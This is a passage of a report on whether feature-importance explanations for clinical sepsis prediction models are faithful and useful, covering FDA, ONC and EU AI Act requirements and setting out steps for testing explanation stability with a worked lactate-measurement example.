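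By this reasoning, even a perfectly faithful list next to a sepsis alarm isn't enough for an independent review. An interpretable model, such as an additive model, would also be a device if it raised the same alarm. Interpretability could still help with slower decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises developers that the more their software is a "black box" to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will consider it a device. Adding a heat map doesn't exempt software that analyses medical images, because such software already fails the first criterion.

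When the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore in 2024, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using sepsis tools the agency hadn't reviewed. How to regulate systems that hospitals build themselves, as Duke did, is still under discussion. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use.

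### The FDA's rules for sepsis software

When the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore, it also set rules for later products of the same type (FDA, 2024). It listed overreliance and misinterpretation among the risks. To reduce these risks, manufacturers must test whether the intended users can operate the device safely and interpret its results correctly. The screen must include the information needed to interpret the output, and the labelling must describe the validation results and warn users not to rely on the output alone.

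These rules don't require a reason for each prediction. A manufacturer could meet them without a SHAP list by providing a risk category, clear instructions and good validation. A SHAP list alone doesn't satisfy the rule about interpretation, because users also need to know when the device may perform poorly. A usability test would reveal overreliance only if it included cases in which the device was wrong, and the order doesn't specify this.

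Manufacturers must also test whether outputs are reproducible when the inputs change slightly. If a feature list counts as an output, the FDA could apply this rule to the list too. The ImmunoScore's five analyses suggest that a manufacturer can currently satisfy the FDA by testing only the score. If the same simulations also tracked the order of the listed features, they would show whether ordinary measurement errors change the list the doctor reads.

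The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is still unfinished. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the January 2025 draft treats transparency and explainability as important for demonstrating safety and effectiveness. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency planned to finalise the guidance over the coming year.

### Information about models in health records

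Software that stores patients' records is subject to different rules, under a certification programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC's HTI-1 rule covers predictive tools that derive relationships from training data. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers of certified record software needn't include such tools, but must give users information about any they do include. Because the duty falls on those developers, it may not apply to an application that a hospital builds for itself.

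HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the required information, which includes the tool's output, its intended and unsuitable uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide this information in plain language and make it accessible to users from the record system. People often call it a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compares it to a nutrition label.

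A SHAP list wouldn't meet this requirement, because it describes one prediction, not the whole tool, as the card does. The card can also contain warnings that no feature list could provide, such as that CORONET ignores complications of cancer treatment. But such a warning helps only if clinicians read it, and the rule lets developers put it behind a link.

ONC may soon remove the model card requirements completely under a proposed rule, HTI-5, described in its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026. According to ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the change would take effect on the date of a final rule, with no transition period for developers. The existing requirements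 remain in force until then.

ONC's reason is a fair challenge to advocates of model cards, since publishing information doesn't prove that anyone uses it. But a hospital also needs this information when it decides whether to buy or switch on a tool, and a study limited to bedside decisions would miss that benefit.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the European Union AI Act's duties for medical software apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that an outside body must certify. The Act calls an organisation that uses such a system, such as a hospital, a "deployer". Three articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, are relevant to explanations.

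| Article | What it requires | What a feature list would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Deployers must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions on accuracy and limitations | Some help with one output, but no accuracy figures or limitations |
| 14, human oversight | People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of overreliance and override it | A possible reason to question the output, but also a possible cause of overreliance |
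| 86, explanation | Deployers must explain the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of the decision | Inputs to the model, but not how the hospital reached its decision |

Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A supplier could therefore argue that a well-described risk category is transparent enough without a feature list. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one aid to understanding an output. A hospital that used a SHAP list for this purpose would still need to know whether its staff overrule incorrect predictions rather than correct ones, because the experiments with clinicians give no reason to assume that they do.

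Article 86 gives the person affected a right to an explanation. Suppose a hospital refuses a patient an intensive-care bed partly because of a risk score. A list headed by age and creatinine would describe the score, but the patient would also need to learn how much weight the doctors gave it and what else they considered. This right is narrower in scope than the other two articles. It covers systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, but not every AI medical device. A sepsis tool for patients already on a ward might therefore fall outside it.

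The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July that the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, were in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, written after the political agreement in May, places medical devices in the second group. Suppliers of sepsis software therefore don't yet have to comply with either article.

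It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed too. It belongs to a different chapter, so the postponement of Chapter III doesn't directly cover it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. Until December 2027, a hospital could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Article 86. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* adds that the amendments clarify how the Act interacts with the rules for particular sectors, so suppliers have to read the Act together with medical device law.

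### Does the law require faithful explanations or interpretable models?

None of these American or European requirements sets a test of faithfulness, though some imply that explanations must be faithful. A doctor can't understand how software applied its logic to a patient from a list that misdescribes that logic, and a false account of a decision would hardly satisfy Article 86. But a developer could follow the FDA's recommendations on decision support without deleting inputs, planting shortcuts or otherwise checking that its list matches the model. If it adjusted the list to agree with medical guidelines, as the developers of the insulin system did, the list might look easier to review but describe the model less accurately.

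A more general rule, which the FDA cites in its letter to Bayesian Health, may offer some protection: device labelling "must be truthful and not misleading". If a manufacturer presented a list in its labelling as the model's reasons, and tests showed that the list often named the wrong inputs, the FDA could object. But it would first need evidence from such tests, and the rules for sepsis software don't require manufacturers to produce it.

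The law gives no preference to interpretable models either. The FDA allows complex and proprietary software if professionals get enough information about its basis, and the EU's requirements concern what users can understand and do. No rule discussed here comes close to Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes where an interpretable model performs equally well, or even to her milder proposal that companies report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A hospital that wants to compare a black box's accuracy with that of interpretable alternatives has to ask for the comparison when it buys the software.

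## Conditions for safe use by clinicians

The law sets no test of whether a list of important features is faithful to the model, so a hospital that shows such lists has to set its own conditions, which should depend on how people will use the lists.

### Four uses

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study in which 112 clinicians and developers worked together on explanations. The developers cared most about interpreting the model, while the clinicians cared most about whether an explanation made medical sense. One display is unlikely to serve both groups, so a hospital should judge each use separately.

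Developers can use explanations to look for faults in a model. Even explanations that are often wrong can help, because developers can test what they suggest by altering the inputs, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between X-rays. The evidence supports this use, but it doesn't justify concluding from normal-looking explanations that a model is sound, since heat maps often failed to reveal faults that researchers had planted.

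Clinicians can use a feature-importance list to notice a wrong or missing input. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the log-odds of sepsis for each mmol/L of lactate, the reference average is 1.5, and someone types 39 instead of 3.9. Lactate's SHAP value rises from 0.48 to 7.5, which puts it at the top of the list, and a doctor who reads "lactate 39" will see the mistake at once. If someone types 0.39 instead, the SHAP value is −0.22 and lactate may not reach the top three. That error is more dangerous because it lowers the estimate. Doctors find such errors by reading the values, and the ranking only suggests which to check first, so the screen should show every value the model received, with the time of measurement, and point out missing ones. This use is reasonable even without a trial, because a doctor can check a recorded value against the laboratory report.

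Before clinicians use a feature-importance list to decide whether to trust a single prediction, the list must accurately reflect what drove the model's prediction for that patient, and it must stay the same when nothing important has changed. Seeing the list must also lead clinicians to reject more wrong predictions, and any increase in the correct predictions they reject must be smaller. Experiments with clinicians don't show that explanations reliably have this effect, so a hospital should allow clinicians to use the list this way only if the product has passed such a test with similar staff and patients.

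Choosing a treatment requires causal evidence, which a feature list doesn't provide even if it is faithful to the model. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, write that non-causal explanations can't guide the choice of an intervention and that developers should state this explicitly. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explanations, agree that an explanation has causal meaning only if the model is causal. The heart specialists in Haas and colleagues' interviews liked counterfactuals as a guide to action, but the researchers warn that anyone using them to choose a treatment must constrain and interpret them carefully.

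### Published guidance on testing explanations

Lago and colleagues, the FDA scientists who proposed testing explanations for stability, plausibility, fidelity and then usefulness, also offer a scorecard that could accompany a device. The first part describes the explanation method, its intended users and task, the cases in which it fails, and how the developers validated it. The second part gives results on the four criteria. In their demonstration, they changed the radiation dose or the rotation of artificial mammograms, and the heat maps changed noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed stable. Their paper isn't FDA policy, and the scorecard has no pass marks because they think developers must justify a threshold for each application.

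CLIX-M is a checklist of 14 items for developers to report, beginning with the purpose of the explanation. Other items cover how certain the explanation is, how well it agrees with other methods, and whether it captures causes. To estimate certainty, Brankovic and colleagues suggest training the model several times on different samples of the data and recording how much each input's importance varies. Their four rules for clinicians are to judge whether the explanation is coherent, know its limitations, know how good the data are, and treat it only as an addition to other evidence.

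One recommendation from Brankovic and colleagues could mislead clinicians. It is to show end users only highly relevant inputs that they can act on, with others at most as optional context. The paper's example of an input to leave out is length of stay, because a doctor can't change how long a patient has already been in hospital. But if length of stay contributed most to the estimate, a doctor who saw only the other inputs would get a false account of the prediction. It would be safer to show length of stay and say that it is not a target for treatment. Showing it could also reveal a wrong admission date.

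*AMA Adopts New Policy Encouraging Transparency* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for clinical AI tools to be explainable and to come with safety and efficacy data. The AMA does not accept explainability as a substitute for evidence such as randomised trials. It also wants an independent body, not the developer, to decide whether a tool is explainable.

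All this guidance is provisional. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that no validated instrument yet measures both an explanation's fidelity and its clinical relevance, and that CLIX-M still needs testing in hospitals. A hospital also cannot assume that researchers have tested the explanation it is buying. Of the 62 studies reviewed in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 18 reported validation through physician feedback, 16 measured fidelity and 10 measured consistency.

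### Nine steps, in order

Steps that could make later ones unnecessary come first. In the table, "published" means a checklist, policy or research paper recommends the step, and "inferred" means the step follows from the experiments and the mathematics.

| Step | Sign that it has failed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Try an interpretable model | Nobody can say how much accuracy the black box adds | Published |
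| Validate the predictions | Predicted risks don't match what happens to local patients | Published |
| State the question the explanation must answer | Staff disagree about what the list means | Published |
| Fix and disclose the background data | The list changes because someone changed the reference patients | Published |
| Test stability within measurement error | The top features change when a result moves within laboratory error | Published, but the pass mark below is illustrative |
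| Test with planted faults | The explanation misses the fault, or shows it for a model without it | Partly published, partly inferred |
| Test on clinicians, with wrong predictions included | Clinicians follow more wrong advice with the explanation than without it | Published |
| Word the display as what moved the model's estimate | Users describe the listed inputs as causes of the illness | Inferred |
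| Monitor the explanation and allow its withdrawal | Lists change after an update and nobody retests them | Audits published, withdrawal inferred |

An interpretable model is the first choice because its terms show exactly how it reached a prediction, so the hospital doesn't have to ask whether a separate explanation is faithful. Another reason, from *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026), is that various attribution methods return the same result for an additive model, at least when they compare the patient with the same reference person. For other models, someone has to choose a definition of feature importance. The hospital would still need the test with clinicians, because people can over-rely on an interpretable model too.

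The model also needs to be validated on local patients, because an explanation can't make up for bad predictions. If 200 of these patients each have a predicted risk of about 30%, about 60 should turn out to have the condition.

Once the predictions are good enough, the hospital should write down what it wants clinicians to learn from the explanation. Padmanabhan and colleagues match SHAP and LIME to the question of why one patient received a certain prediction. To show how predicted risk changes with lactate across many patients, they recommend partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output as one input varies, and advise against SHAP. If a doctor wants to know what the model would predict for a patient with a lactate of 2, the software should run the model with that value. If nobody can state a question whose answer would affect a decision, the hospital should not display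 the explanation.

Feature attributions depend on the background data against which a patient is compared. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attribution fundamentally. For lactate, zero is the worst of these choices because no living patient has a lactate of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) endorses the rule that anyone presenting SHAP values should name the version they computed, because versions that break the correlations between inputs answer a different question from versions that keep them. A supplier should therefore disclose the version and the reference patients, and keep both the same until the hospital has repeated its tests.

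The supplier should run the planted-fault tests on copies of the model, since a hospital usually can't retrain a commercial product. It could add a meaningless ward code to the training data and make the code agree with the outcome in 90% of cases. If changing a patient's code then changes the prediction, the copy relies on the code, and the explanation should list it. For a second copy, trained with random codes, the explanation should leave the code out. The second copy is needed because the maps of tagged hand X-rays highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. The supplier should also plant faults that depend on a combination of features, such as a lower risk for asthmatics over 65. Lago and colleagues recommend two related checks, one with randomised weights and one with a simple model whose workings are known.

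In the test with clinicians, both groups should see the same predictions, but only one should see the explanations. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* likewise recommends comparing explanations with the model's raw output and checking whether clinicians trust incorrect predictions too much. To have enough wrong predictions to analyse, researchers will usually need to include more than clinicians would normally meet, then weight the results by the real error rate. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians 2 percentage points more accurate when the model is right and 6 points less accurate when it is wrong. If 10% of predictions are wrong, overall accuracy rises by 1.2 points, but if 30% are wrong, it falls by 0.4 points. The hospital should see the results for right and wrong predictions separately, because a small average gain may not justify the extra harm to patients for whom the model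 is wrong.

The display could read, "Compared with other adults in this emergency department, these values raised the model's estimate most." A heading such as "Causes of sepsis risk" encourages doctors to treat the listed values. The screen should also name important facts the model doesn't use, as the cancer patients in the CORONET experiment would have needed. To check the wording, the hospital can ask users what would happen to the patient if a drug lowered the lactate. Users who answer from the list have misunderstood it, because it doesn't show the effects of treatment.

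The hospital should repeat these tests after every model update, and whenever it changes its laboratory equipment or how it codes data. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that explanations of medical images changed between phases of training even for cases that the model continued to classify correctly. Between updates, the hospital should count how often clinicians overrule right and wrong predictions. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that the AMA now also demands audits of AI used in care. Someone should have the authority to switch off the list while leaving the risk estimate on, so that the hospital can remove a faulty explanation without losing a useful alarm.

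### A stability check with 20 runs

Suppose a black-box model has assigned a patient these shares of the log-odds of sepsis: 0.90 for age, 0.60 for heart rate, 0.50 for lactate and 0.48 for creatinine. The screen shows only the three features with the largest shares. The recorded lactate is 4.0 mmol/L, and near that value lactate's share rises by 0.2 for each additional mmol/L while the other shares stay the same. If the lactate reading had been below 3.9, the screen would have shown creatinine instead of lactate.

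How easily that could happen depends on the device. In *Lactate point-of-care testing for acidosis*, van Horssen, Schuurman and colleagues (2015) repeatedly measured control samples on two bedside devices over 11 days. The standard deviation was 1.1% of the average reading on the i-STAT and 5.5% on the StatStrip. If these percentages also hold at 4.0 mmol/L, the standard deviations there are 0.044 mmol/L on the i-STAT and 0.22 mmol/L on the StatStrip.

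For each of the 20 runs, the software draws a lactate value from a normal distribution around 4.0 with the device's standard deviation, $s$. It uses a new random seed each time, because a fixed seed would hide the sampling noise, but it keeps the same reference patients. The hospital shows a feature only if it reaches the top three in at least 18 runs. If the explanation software adds no noise of its own, the chance that lactate reaches the top three in any one run is

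$$\Phi\left(\frac{4.0-3.9}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.99 for the i-STAT and 0.68 for the StatStrip.

| Feature (invented patient) | Share of log-odds | Average runs in top three, i-STAT | Average runs in top three, StatStrip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.90 | 20 | 20 |
| Heart rate | 0.60 | 20 | 20 |
| Lactate | 0.50 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
| Creatinine | 0.48 | 0.2 | 6.5 |

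With the i-STAT, lactate will almost certainly pass. With the StatStrip, lactate and creatinine will probably both fail, although an error of one standard deviation changes the predicted risk by only about one percentage point. In that case, the screen should list age and heart rate and add that lactate and creatinine contributed about equally. Without that note, a doctor might think that neither mattered.

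The hospital should use the variation it measures on its own devices. van Horssen and colleagues also give a total allowable error of 30.4% for lactate, but that is the most error a laboratory may tolerate, and using it would make stable lists look unstable. The devices can also differ systematically. On average, the StatStrip read 5.3% lower than the main laboratory analyser, and the i-STAT read 1.6% higher. A sample that measures 4.0 on the analyser would therefore read about 3.8 on the StatStrip and about 4.1 on the i-STAT. Of these two readings, only the StatStrip's puts creatinine ahead of lactate. Repeated runs around one device's reading can't reveal this difference.

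Requiring a feature to rank in the top three in 18 of 20 runs is a rough test. A feature that ranks there in only 80% of runs over the long term would still pass 21% of the time, while one that ranks there in 90% would fail 32% of the time. With 100 runs and a threshold of 90, the 80% feature would pass less than 1% of the time. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes a formal alternative, with software that keeps sampling until a statistical test confirms the top features at an error rate chosen in advance. With an error rate of 10%, at least nine repetitions in ten should return the same set of features. The method uses a special test because ordinary tests produce too many false positives when someone keeps adding data until the result is significant. For the same reason, a hospital using the simple rule should fix the number of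 runs beforehand. The formal method deals with random sampling, so the hospital would still have to vary the lactate.

A feature that passes has stayed near the top of the list for this patient under the errors tested. A fuller check would vary all the measurements at once and include patients close to the alarm threshold, where Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that SHAP can be unstable. Even passing that check wouldn't prove that the list is faithful, because a list can be steadier but less accurate, as Hwang and colleagues found in their experiments. It also wouldn't prove that the prediction is right, that the features cause the illness, or that seeing the list will improve clinicians' decisions.

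### At the bedside

When an explanation looks wrong, the clinician should first compare the values on the screen with the patient and the laboratory report. If a value is wrong or out of date, someone should correct it and run the model again. If the values are right, the clinician should ask whether the model lacks an important fact, such as recent chemotherapy, and if so, take it into account separately.

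If neither check explains the odd list, the clinician usually can't find the cause at the bedside. The explanation may misdescribe the model, or the model may have learned a harmful pattern. The model may also be using the input sensibly in a way the list can't show, such as using a patient's age to interpret blood pressure. An odd list is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an alarm. The clinician should set the list aside and decide from the examination, the tests and the alarm's known reliability. If the estimated risk is low but the patient looks seriously ill, the clinician should act on what they see.

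Clinicians should also report any case in which the list of important features looks strange. Cinà and colleagues suggest that individual users who check the reasons behind predictions can help uncover problems that affect many patients. A developer can learn little from one strange list, but thirty from the same ward may help the developer find a faulty data feed.

A list of features that looks right is no reason for more confidence in the prediction. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a study of explanations for heart tracings, points out that agreement with clinical guidelines proves neither that the model follows them nor that the explanation is faithful. Even a faithful and medically sensible list can accompany a wrong prediction. For example, a patient who has just had a seizure may have high lactate and a fast pulse without any infection. A sepsis model could raise a false alarm for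 this patient, and the explanation could correctly show that these two values raised the model's estimate.

Suppose a model is right in 700 of 1,000 predictions, and 90% of its feature-importance lists look sensible whether it is right or wrong. Clinicians then see sensible lists with 630 right predictions and 270 wrong ones, so a prediction with a sensible list is still right 70% of the time. If only 80% of the lists for wrong predictions look sensible, the figure rises only to 72%. Brankovic and colleagues advise judging whether an explanation is coherent, but this is useful for finding mistakes, not for confirming predictions. A positive blood culture would justify more confidence that the patient has an infection, because it is evidence the model didn't have.
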